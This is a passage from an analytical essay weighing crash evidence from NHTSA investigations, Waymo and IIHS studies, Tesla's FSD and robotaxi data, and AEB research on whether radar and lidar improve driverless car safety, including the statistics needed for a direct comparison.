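NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is more directly relevant to the case for radar. FSD steers, brakes and navigates on ordinary roads, but the driver must supervise it. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* quotes NHTSA as saying that the system "relies exclusively on vision-based cameras" and software to detect the road ahead.

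NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in which conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, the latest stage. In its opening document, NHTSA (2026) lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles. It was reviewing six more crashes for a possible connection, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes that Tesla may have under-reported such crashes, so the true number may be higher.

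NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's system fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and fails to warn the driver appropriately. Tesla introduced software to detect degraded cameras when it dropped radar and began relying on cameras alone, FOX 13 Seattle reports. The agency is therefore examining a safeguard that became more important once the cars no longer had radar as a backup.

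This kind of failure is hard to detect with cameras alone. If fog hides a stopped car, the software may receive an image that resembles an empty road. It can look for signs such as low contrast, but only in the camera's own output. A working radar provides an independent check. If the radar repeatedly measures an object 60 metres ahead and the camera detects nothing there, the mismatch is evidence that the camera may be missing something, even if the software can't yet identify the object.

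Tesla might be able to correct the suspected defect without adding radar, by making FSD warn drivers sooner, slow down or refuse to operate in poor visibility. A warning helps less if fog or low sun also keeps the driver from seeing the road. Radar could help in that case, but only if the software could brake without confirmation from the camera.

NHTSA's investigation identifies a plausible way for camera-only driving to fail, but does not estimate how many crashes radar would prevent. It covers nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles. Its figures do not include the miles driven with FSD in poor visibility or the crashes of comparable cars with radar, so they do not show that FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver or a car with radar.

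### Sensors and the fear of false braking

Concern about false braking influenced the design of both cars in the fatal crashes. NHTSA says Tesla's classification software was designed to avoid false braking, and Uber gave the same reason for its one-second pause, during which a car at 43 mph travels 19 metres. In both cases, the engineers accepted a greater risk of missing a real hazard in return for fewer false alarms, and relied on the driver, who was not watching the road in either crash.

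A second sensor can ease this trade-off by confirming an obstacle without a delay. If radar and lidar both locate a solid object in the car's path, the software has less reason to wait before braking. A camera-only system can check the next image, but it may make the same mistake again, such as identifying a tree's shadow as an obstacle.

Uber's car had several sensors that could confirm one another, but its software still delayed braking. The woman entered the car's path only about 1.5 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop within Uber's braking limits, so agreement among the sensors about where she was would not have been enough. To stop in time, the software had to predict from her earlier positions that she would walk into the lane. By contrast, better sensing could have made a difference in the Williston crash, but only if the software would brake for an object it had not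 been trained to recognise.

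## What the records of driverless fleets can show

The record of a driverless fleet includes every kind of hazard the cars met, with no driver on board to correct the system's mistakes. Waymo, whose cars use cameras, radar and lidar, has by far the largest record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to its safety data page.

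### Waymo's results

Waymo compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The last figure rests on only three crashes, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%.

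The reductions vary by type of crash. These are the main types of crash that injured someone:

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
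| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. But Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include cases in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind, which better forward sensing would rarely prevent.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, separates rear-end crashes by which vehicle hit the other. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% lower than that of human drivers. Even with so few crashes, the data are consistent with a reduction of at least 63%. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, though chance could explain that difference.

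The IIHS study found one pedestrian crash, compared with about four expected of human drivers, and these numbers are too small to be useful by themselves. Waymo's later count of seven injury crashes against 93 is much stronger evidence. Teoh and colleagues also mention a more recent crash, under investigation by the NTSB, in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

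### Choosing the human benchmark

Waymo bases its benchmark on police reports and traffic data from the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Crashes are more common on dense city streets, so Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the places where its cars drive most. It doesn't adjust for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

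Waymo also raises the benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that drivers never report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so human drivers probably look slightly better on those measures than they are.

The human benchmark strongly affects each city's result. Waymo's injury crash rate was between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, while the human benchmark ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The gap between Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 65% reduction in Los Angeles therefore reflects the different human benchmarks much more than how its own cars performed.

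Teoh and colleagues used a very different benchmark, the human crash rate for each whole urban area, and did not add unreported crashes. Instead, they read the descriptions of 736 crashes that driverless-car companies had reported to NHTSA and kept the 22% that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Their human rate for injury crashes in San Francisco was 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of the human rate Waymo used. By this method, Waymo's cars still had 76% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds across the four cities studied.

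Injury comparisons also favour cars with nobody inside. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos in police-reportable crashes were empty. Jang (2026) estimates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that cause an injury. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as injury crashes. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

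### Evidence from other data

Other companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes, so their crash rates can't be calculated from those reports. Jang compared the mix of crashes instead. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

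This is the quasi-induced exposure method from the AEB studies, so the ratio would be misleading if abrupt braking led other drivers to hit the cars more often. Jang found no sign of this. Without Waymo, the ratio was similar, at 14 per 100, but there were so few crashes that the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 45.

Jang's study also shows why researchers should be careful with companies' descriptions of crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but a language model given the descriptions identified it as such in only 7. Jang therefore based the main rear-end result on the contact data.

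Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare liability insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those expected of human drivers. Liability claims are a rough measure of fault, so they leave out many crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo (2024) reports 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Human Progress, a website about improvements in living standards, reports nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with 78 and 26 expected of human drivers. Both injury claims were still open.

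The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have AEB and other driver assistance. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these drivers. At their claim rates, Waymo would have had about 64 property damage claims and 20 injury claims. The safety features in newer human-driven cars therefore account for only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

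### Tesla's supervised system

Most of Tesla's data concern its supervised Full Self-Driving system (FSD). The most detailed figures are in *Article 39*, a dashboard the company prepared to support approval in Europe. It covers 1.91 billion miles that North American owners drove with FSD from January to October 2025.

Tesla calls a collision "major" if it triggers an airbag or another single-use restraint in the Tesla. It attributes the collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the previous five seconds, so a driver who takes over at the last moment does not remove the crash from FSD's record. The table compares FSD with Teslas that people drove manually but that had AEB and other active safety features:

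| Type of road | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% |
| Arterial roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% |
| Urban collector roads | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% |
| Local access roads | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% |

Separating highways from other roads was important because owners drove 63% of their FSD miles on highways, compared with 46% of their manual miles. Pooling all roads would give a reduction of 61%, but the reduction would have been 49% if manual drivers had covered the same mix of roads as FSD.

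Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, traffic or time of day. If owners turn FSD off in heavy rain, the manual group includes more of the difficult miles. The cars may also differ, because the FSD figures come only from cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, while Tesla's definition of the manual group has no such restriction.

The dashboard's other benchmark suggests how large such differences can be. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 67% fewer major collisions per highway mile than early Teslas without them. AEB roughly halves the rear-end crashes it is designed to prevent, so active safety features are unlikely to have prevented two-thirds of all major collisions. Differences in the cars' ages or their drivers probably explain much of the gap. The 71% to 90% reduction in major collisions that Tesla claims for FSD compared with these older cars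 is therefore a poor measure of FSD's effect.

The bigger problem for judging the cameras is that a driver was supervising them. The FSD cars had 382 major collisions, and their collision rate would be the same whether their drivers prevented 20 others or 20,000. The rate is useful for judging a supervised car, but it doesn't show how FSD would perform alone.

Tesla also reports that its engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in Europe without a collision due to the system's performance. At the North American rate, even ordinary owners would average only about 0.16 major collisions over that distance, so a clean record is very weak evidence of safety.

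Federal crash counts are harder still to interpret. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. Without mileage data, this count can't show whether the systems became more dangerous or people used them more.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical commentary, argues that crashes are rising faster than mileage. It also notes that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in less than a year. At the 2025 rates in Tesla's dashboard, that shift would raise the overall major collision rate by about 7% even if FSD remained equally safe on each type of road.

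### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars. Each had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat who could intervene. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counts 14 crashes in Tesla's reports to NHTSA.

EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) estimates that Tesla's robotaxis had covered 800,000 miles and calculates that they crashed nearly nine times as often as human drivers, assuming that human drivers have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. But that figure counts each crash once, even when it involves two vehicles, whereas a fleet's crash rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes.

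Waymo uses national data for 2022 to illustrate the difference between counting crashes and counting the vehicles in them. That year, 5.9 million police-reported crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is one crash every 540,000 miles but one vehicle in a crash every 304,000 miles. At the per-vehicle rate, a human driver would expect to be in about 2.6 police-reported crashes over 800,000 miles, and Tesla's 14 would be about five times as many.

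Even this ratio is probably too high, because Tesla had to report some crashes that human drivers would not report to the police. EVXL acknowledges the mismatch and puts the ratio at about 3.5 after allowing for unreported human crashes. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were police-reportable, as in the IIHS study, about three would count, which is roughly the human average. The real share is probably higher, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025. The early record, which comes from cars that a monitor was watching, is therefore consistent with a crash rate anywhere from average to several times worse.

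Tesla began offering rides without a monitor in January 2026, according to *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (EVXL, 2026). *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company announced this mileage and safety record in July. "Notable incidents" has no standard definition. The total had passed one million miles by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026).

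Tesla published its first safety report on the driverless service on 22 October. A machine-written summary, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), gives the total distance driven as 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) in seven cities. It reports no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Over the same distance, human drivers would be expected to have nine crashes with injuries and four with airbag deployments.

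A count of zero is very unlikely to be due to chance when nine injury crashes were expected, but it could depend on how an injury crash is defined. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a federal report from September about a car in Dallas that hit a pothole at about 29 mph. One of its two passengers alleged having sought medical care. Waymo counts crashes in which someone alleges an injury, so one such case could raise the count above zero. But if a monitor was aboard, the incident would fall outside Tesla's driverless figures.

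Tesla's new Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*). The two crashes with reported injuries happened during faster tests with a driver aboard. The total of eight therefore combines crashes from a taxi service and a test programme, and shouldn't be used as the crash count for driverless service.

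### Comparing Waymo and Tesla

The two companies' figures differ in almost every respect:

| | Waymo | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Tesla driverless robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 1.91 billion, January to October 2025 | 3.1 million, to 18 October 2026 |
| Crash definition | Any injury, serious injury, or an airbag in any vehicle | An airbag or similar restraint in the Tesla | Any injury, an airbag, or a person on foot or a bicycle struck |
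| Human role | No driver; remote staff give advice | Driver supervises and can take over | No driver or monitor; remote operators can intervene |
| Roads | City streets in five areas | All roads, mostly highways | Seven cities |
| Benchmark | Local human drivers, adjusted for location | Teslas driven manually | Human drivers, from police data |
| Who computed it | Waymo; IIHS studied a smaller sample independently | Tesla, after a data audit with the Dutch vehicle authority | Tesla |

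Human supervision of FSD is enough to rule out using its record to rank Tesla's and Waymo's driverless systems. Differences in crash definitions and roads can also reverse the ranking. Tesla's apparent advantage of about 30% comes from comparing FSD's 0.20 major collisions per million miles with Waymo's 0.29 airbag-deployment crashes per million miles.

But Waymo's figure includes airbags in other people's vehicles. Airbags in Waymo's own cars deployed about 0.05 times per million miles. The rate for Tesla's FSD on non-highway roads was 0.34, about seven times as high. That comparison isn't fair either, because Tesla also counts other restraints, such as seat-belt tensioners, and its cars drive in many places that Waymo's do not.

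Tesla's driverless robotaxis are a closer match for Waymo, since neither fleet has a person ready to take the wheel. The main problem with this comparison is Tesla's low mileage. Tesla's record of no injury crashes in 3.1 million miles does not show that its cars are safer than Waymo's, because a fleet with Waymo's injury crash rate would average about two over that distance and would have none about one time in eight. The gap in mileage is still growing, even though Tesla's robotaxis drove more than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo drives seven times as many miles a week nationally.

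### Why a fair comparison would not isolate the sensors

If researchers compared the two fleets on the same streets, at the same hours and with the same definition of a crash, and found that Waymo's cars crashed half as often, lidar and radar might explain all, some or none of the difference.

Waymo's cars use detailed maps, and Quartz (2026) reports that they drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance. A map can show a junction behind a bend before any sensor detects it. The software that predicts other people's movements and chooses a path also differs between the companies, and the Tempe crash showed that such software can fail even when the sensors work.

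Cruise, GM's former robotaxi company, also used cameras, radar and lidar. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped its driverless service that October. In the IIHS study, 29% of Cruise's police-reportable driverless crashes were side-on collisions, compared with 17% of Waymo's. Cruise's mileage is missing, so these figures do not show which company crashed more often. But the two companies' records evidently differed even though they used the same types of sensor.

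Speed and caution also affect crash risk. Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit. Tesla has asked permission for FSD in Europe to exceed the limit it detects when doing so matches the surrounding traffic. A car travelling at 30 mph needs 44% more braking distance than one at 25 mph, so a difference in speed could outweigh a moderate difference in sensing.

Remote staff could also prevent or cause crashes. Waymo's remote staff give its cars information in unusual situations. According to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, Tesla's remote operators sometimes intervene, and one of the company's filings concerns a crash classed as a remote operator collision. Teoh and colleagues point out that the federal data do not distinguish remote advice from remote driving.

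The area and hours of service are harder to adjust for, because they can depend on the sensors. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, for example, stop at 11 pm, which prevents some of the crashes that the cameras' weakness in the dark might otherwise cause. The weakness then shortens the hours of service without raising the crash rate, so comparing two fleets only during the hours when both operate would not reveal it. An average crash rate can also hide rare failures, such as the crashes in fog and glare that led NHTSA to investigate FSD.

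### Removing a sensor from one system

Testing one driverless system with and without a particular type of sensor would avoid most of these problems. Waymo's published crash rates combine all its generations of hardware and software to keep the sample large, so they do not provide this comparison. Splitting the results by generation would not isolate the effect of lidar or radar either, because the newer cars still use cameras, lidar and radar, though with fewer cameras and lidars than the previous generation.

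Waymo claims, without giving figures, that visibility was far better with all three sensor types. This claim is more relevant because it compares versions of the same company's models. But better visibility does not necessarily mean fewer crashes, since the software might already have detected every hazard in time with cameras alone. Alternatively, the extra detections might prevent a few very serious crashes.

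Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system driving each vehicle involved. The simulated system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Researchers could repeat the simulations with lidar or radar removed and count the additional collisions to estimate how sensor redundancy affects crash risk.

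They would need to retrain the software for each set of sensors. Otherwise they would be testing how badly a system copes with unexpectedly losing a sensor, as in Park and colleagues' tests with a blocked camera. The simulation would also have to reproduce what a camera, radar or lidar would have recorded in each crash, including the effects of glare, spray and darkness.

The developer would also have to adjust how the cars drive. A company that relied on cameras alone might slow its cars down in fog or keep them off the road. A simulation that left their speed unchanged would overstate the increase in crashes from removing lidar, and would leave out the slower journeys and cancelled rides.

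## How far AEB evidence carries over to driverless cars

A driverless car has a harder task than AEB because it has to handle every hazard itself, whereas AEB has to work only when a driver has failed.

### The driver as backup

Suppose a car with AEB meets λ hazards per million miles, where a hazard is a situation that will end in a crash unless someone brakes or steers. If the driver fails to handle a share h of these hazards, and AEB fails to prevent a crash in a share m of those failures, the car has λ·h·m crashes per million miles. A driverless car has no driver to handle hazards first, so if its system mishandles a share m′ of all hazards, it has λ·m′ crashes per million miles.

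NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* counts 10.9 million vehicles in police-reported crashes over 3.25 trillion miles, or about 3.4 per million miles. That is an estimate of λ·h. Nobody counts the hazards that drivers handle successfully, so λ and h are unknown separately. If cars meet 1,000 hazards per million miles, drivers mishandle about 1 in 300:

| Who handles the hazards | Share mishandled | Crashes per million miles |
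|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 1 in 300 | 3.3 |
| Driver, backed up by AEB that misses half | 1 in 600 | 1.7 |
| The same AEB with no driver | 1 in 2 | 500 |
| Driverless system that misses 1 in 300 | 1 in 300 | 3.3 |
| Driverless system that misses 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 1,500 | 0.7 |

AEB that misses half of all hazards still halves crashes when it backs up a driver, but a car relying on the same system alone would crash every 2,000 miles. To match human drivers, a driverless car must miss hazards no more often than they do (m′ ≤ h), which here means at most 1 in 300. To match drivers who have AEB, it must miss at most 1 in 600. If cars actually meet 10,000 hazards per million miles, drivers mishandle only 1 in 3,000, and the driverless car must be ten times as reliable as in the table.

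In a year of data that Flannagan and colleagues collected from Cadillacs, the driver was also braking in about half of AEB's activations. Brake assist strengthens the driver's own hard braking, and activations that included it accounted for about 72% of the total speed reduction in the longer activations above 10 mph. Some of the benefit of these systems therefore depends on the driver braking, even if late.

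### How a driver can hide a difference between sensors

The model also shows why a small difference between two AEB systems could become a large one without a driver. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 hazards occur in blinding glare. Drivers mishandle 3 of the 990 ordinary hazards and 3% of the 10 in glare. Camera-only and fusion AEB each prevent half of the ordinary crashes. In glare, the camera-only system misses every hazard, while the fusion system misses one in ten.

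Now remove the driver, and suppose that better software reduces the ordinary hazards missed to one per million miles for both systems, while their performance in glare stays the same. These are the crashes per million miles:

| | Camera-only | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| With a driver, ordinary conditions | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| With a driver, glare | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| **With a driver, total** | **1.8** | **1.53** |
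| No driver, ordinary conditions | 1 | 1 |
| No driver, glare | 10 | 1 |
| **No driver, total** | **11** | **2** |

Fusion reduces crashes by 15% with a driver, which is about the upper end of the GM estimates, and by 82% without one. The camera's weakness in glare hardly showed in the crash data with a driver, because the driver was handling 97% of the hazards in those conditions.

But the gap could also disappear. If the camera-only car recognised the glare and pulled over early enough to avoid nine of the ten hazards, both cars would have two crashes. And if the 15% had come from something other than the sensors, such as GM's 50 mph limit on camera-only AEB, there might have been no gap to apply to driverless cars. The same AEB result is therefore compatible with either a fivefold difference between driverless cars or no difference at all.

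### From the last second to the whole drive

AEB operates for a tiny part of the time a car is on the road. In 44% of the Cadillacs, neither AEB nor brake assist activated once during the study. The whole group had 1,237 activations in about 400,000 hours of driving, assuming an average speed of 30 mph. Most activations lasted much less than a second, but even at a full second each, they would total about 21 minutes. A driverless system would have to use its sensors for all 400,000 hours, including every merge and turn.

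A driverless system controls the car all the time, so it can also avoid crashes in ways that AEB can't. *Effectiveness of Automatic Emergency Braking for Protection of Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (Haus, 2021) found that most pedestrians and cyclists were visible for at least one second before the crash, but that even an idealised AEB system could not prevent every collision. A car travelling at 40 mph covers 18 metres in a second. If a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead and the car immediately brakes at 0.7 g, it still hits them at about 19 mph. With the same sensors and braking, a driverless car that had already slowed to 30 mph because parked vehicles blocked its view could stop in 13 metres and avoid the collision.

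Removing the driver also changes how readily a car should brake. Suppose a crash is 1,000 times as harmful as a false stop, and that a driver who has not yet reacted will still do so in time in nine cases out of ten. If AEB fails to brake for a real hazard, the expected harm equals that of 100 false stops, so it should brake when the odds of a real hazard are better than 1 to 100. Without a driver, the expected harm equals that of 1,000 false stops, so the car should brake when the odds are better than 1 to 1,000.

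A driverless car should therefore act on evidence ten times weaker, which means more false alarms unless its sensors are better at ruling out harmless objects, so a second sensor could be more useful in a driverless car. However, the car can also respond to weak evidence by slowing gently, as ACC does, and use the extra time to collect more data, which AEB usually has too little time left to do.

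Carmakers have to worry that false braking will lead drivers to switch AEB off. Passengers in a driverless car cannot switch off its automatic braking, but they also cannot press the accelerator when the car stops for no reason on a busy road.

### Rear-end crashes and all the others

The best AEB evidence concerns rear-end crashes, which are a minority of all crashes. Leslie and colleagues calculate that GM's fusion AEB would prevent 14% of all police-reported crashes if every vehicle in the United States had it. Rear-end crashes made up 31% of the total in the data they used, and the system prevented 45% of them (0.31 × 0.45 ≈ 0.14).

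The same calculation with the 40% estimate for camera-only AEB gives 12%. The difference between the two systems is about 1.6% of all crashes, and radar may not explain all of it. A driverless car also has to avoid other types of crash, and the comparison between GM's systems provides no evidence about those.

Rear-end crashes are an even smaller part of the problem when it comes to deaths. These are NHTSA's figures for 2023:

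| Type of crash | Share of all crashes | Share of fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 28.5% | 7.2% |
| Vehicles colliding at an angle | 22.7% | 18.7% |
| Sideswipe | 14.8% | 2.6% |
| Collision with a fixed object | 14.2% | 27.5% |
| Head-on | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Pedestrian | 1.1% | 18.0% |

If rear-end crashes made up the same share of crashes as in 2023, fitting every vehicle with fusion AEB would prevent about 13% of all crashes. If PARTS's 41.8% reduction in serious and fatal rear-end crashes holds for fatal rear-end crashes alone, fatal crashes overall would fall by only 3%. Some vehicles already had AEB in 2023, so the further reduction from fitting it to the rest would be smaller.

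These figures cover only rear-end crashes, so radar or lidar might prevent more deaths than they indicate. Better sensing might also help with pedestrians in the dark or vehicles crossing a junction, but estimating that benefit requires other evidence.

### The case for applying AEB evidence

The best reason to apply AEB evidence to driverless cars is that their sensors are subject to the same physics as those in AEB systems. The AAA Foundation, the motoring association's research charity, warns that some AEB systems may not work in rain, fog or glare, depending on the technology they use. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". If glare saturates a camera's image, the information is missing whether an AEB system or a self-driving system uses that image.

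Dmitri Dolgov gave several examples from Waymo's cars in the talk that Electrek reported. In a Phoenix dust storm, the camera image showed almost nothing while the lidar clearly detected a pedestrian at the roadside. In another case, children chased dogs across an unlit street. These examples show that lidar sometimes detects people that a camera misses, but Dolgov chose them to make a point and did not say how often such situations arise.

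Sterling Anderson, who ran Tesla's Autopilot programme in 2015 and 2016 and is now GM's chief product officer, also argues for radar on the basis of physics. In an interview described in IT之家's *前特斯拉Autopilot负责人抨击纯视觉方案* (2026), he said that a camera-only system is bound to fail in some situations, such as thick fog. He has a commercial interest in this view, because GM plans to sell a Cadillac with lidar, radar and cameras in 2028.

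Failures in AEB tests are better evidence about driverless cars than successes are. If a type of camera cannot detect a stopped car in fog during an AEB test, a driverless car with the same camera will probably have trouble detecting one in fog too. Detecting a stopped car on a clear day is much weaker evidence that the camera can support a whole journey.

Even a physical limit on a sensor does not have to cause crashes, because a car can adapt to it. If fog limits a camera's range to 40 metres, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 0.4 g on a wet road can stop within that distance from about 35 mph. A camera-only car could therefore avoid stationary obstacles by driving slowly, provided it detected how poor its view was. On a fast road, though, driving slowly might increase its risk of being hit from behind.

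### The case against applying it

Besides having no driver, driverless cars differ from cars with AEB in their sensors, their software and their rules for combining sensor data. Many AEB systems cover only the area ahead, with one camera and perhaps one conventional radar, while a Waymo has cameras, radars and lidars covering every direction.

Radar has also changed since GM built many of the cars in its studies. When Tesla removed radar in 2021, Musk said that high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone but did not yet exist. Many such radars are now on sale, according to IT之家. AEB studies of older radars may understate what modern radar could add. Cameras and vision software have improved as well, so radar's advantage over cameras alone may have grown or shrunk.

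The rule for combining sensor data may matter even more. In the IIHS clothing tests, two cars with radar hit most of the dummies, possibly because their software required the camera to confirm a pedestrian. If so, the result would have little bearing on a driverless car whose software could brake on radar or lidar data alone.

A driverless car may also use information that AEB doesn't have. Waymo treats its detailed maps as another input and finds them especially helpful in poor visibility. Anderson says that training a vision system alongside lidar helps the vision system improve faster. If so, lidar could make a car safer partly by improving its camera software, and testing a finished car with its lidar removed would not reveal that benefit.

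One part of Waymo's system resembles AEB. Waymo describes a separate software layer that checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block one that risks a collision. If the main system mishandles 1 hazard in 300 and the checking layer catches half of those mistakes, the car mishandles 1 in 600, the same rate as the driver with AEB in the first table. But the checking layer adds no protection against mistakes it shares with the main system.

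### Why this is a problem for both sides

TechSpot's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* reports that Tesla defended its camera-only approach in 2022 by arguing that its camera-only cars had kept or improved their safety ratings and were better at automatic braking for pedestrians. But a camera-only system can be excellent at AEB and still miss far too many hazards to drive alone. The system in the first table that halves crashes would need to miss 1/150 as many hazards to replace the driver.

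Supporters of radar and lidar face the same problem. GM's fusion AEB probably prevented more crashes than its camera-only AEB, but this doesn't show that a driverless car needs radar, and the comparison did not include lidar. A developer might close the gap with much better camera software, or by making the car drive more slowly in poor visibility.

Anderson and Dolgov both distinguish driver assistance from driverless cars. Anderson can therefore accept GM's own finding that its camera-only AEB achieved most of the benefit of its fusion AEB, and still believe that cameras alone are inadequate for driving. But given this distinction, neither can use the success of fusion AEB as strong evidence for fusion in driverless cars.

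### How much data a direct comparison needs

The most direct way to settle the question would be to run two otherwise identical driverless fleets with different sensors and count their crashes. Suppose the fleets drive equal distances, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a 10% difference, they would need this many crashes in each group:

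n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 0.9)² ≈ 1,400

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the difference appears squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of crashes needed. The last column assumes 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, which is within the range of Waymo's rates in different cities:

| Difference between the fleets | Crashes needed in each | Miles needed in each |
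|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 | 47 million |
| 20% | 315 | 450 million |
| 10% | 1,400 | 2 billion |
| 5% | 6,000 | 8.5 billion |

Researchers have established that AEB works but not how much radar adds, because smaller effects take more crashes to detect. A few dozen crashes in each group are enough to detect a halving of crashes, but detecting a difference of 5% to 15% takes hundreds or thousands.

Detecting a 10% difference in injury crashes would take 4 billion miles across the two fleets. Waymo's cars cover about 380,000 driverless miles a day, according to Electrek, so the comparison would take 29 years at that pace. Researchers could reduce the miles needed by focusing on conditions where the sensors should differ most. If radar halved crashes in fog, about 33 fog crashes per fleet would be enough to detect the difference, although collecting them could still take a long time.

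Fatal crashes are much rarer, and the usual shortcut for working out how many miles without a death are needed to put an upper limit on their rate is the rule of three. If deaths occur at an average rate r per mile, the chance of none in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. A fleet with no deaths in 3/r miles has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below r. The US rate in 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), so a fleet would need to drive 273 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that its rate is lower.

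Waymo (2026) reports a total of 270 million miles, so even the largest driverless fleet has covered only about the minimum distance. The test also requires that nobody has died in any crash involving the fleet, including crashes that other drivers caused. The national average is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes rural roads and motorways.

As with police-reported crashes, the fairer benchmark counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. In 2023, 58,319 vehicles were in fatal crashes, or 1.8 per 100 million miles, which reduces the required distance to 167 million miles. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites a different estimate that requires 99% confidence, under which a car would need to drive 725,000 miles without any crash, or 300 million miles without a fatal one.

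By the simple calculation above, a fleet with one death would need to drive 431 million miles, instead of 273 million, to show the same thing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) calculates the extra distance with a method that also accounts for how confident engineers already were in the design. With this method, strong evidence from other kinds of testing can reduce the mileage needed, but people who disagree about that evidence will also disagree about how many miles are needed.

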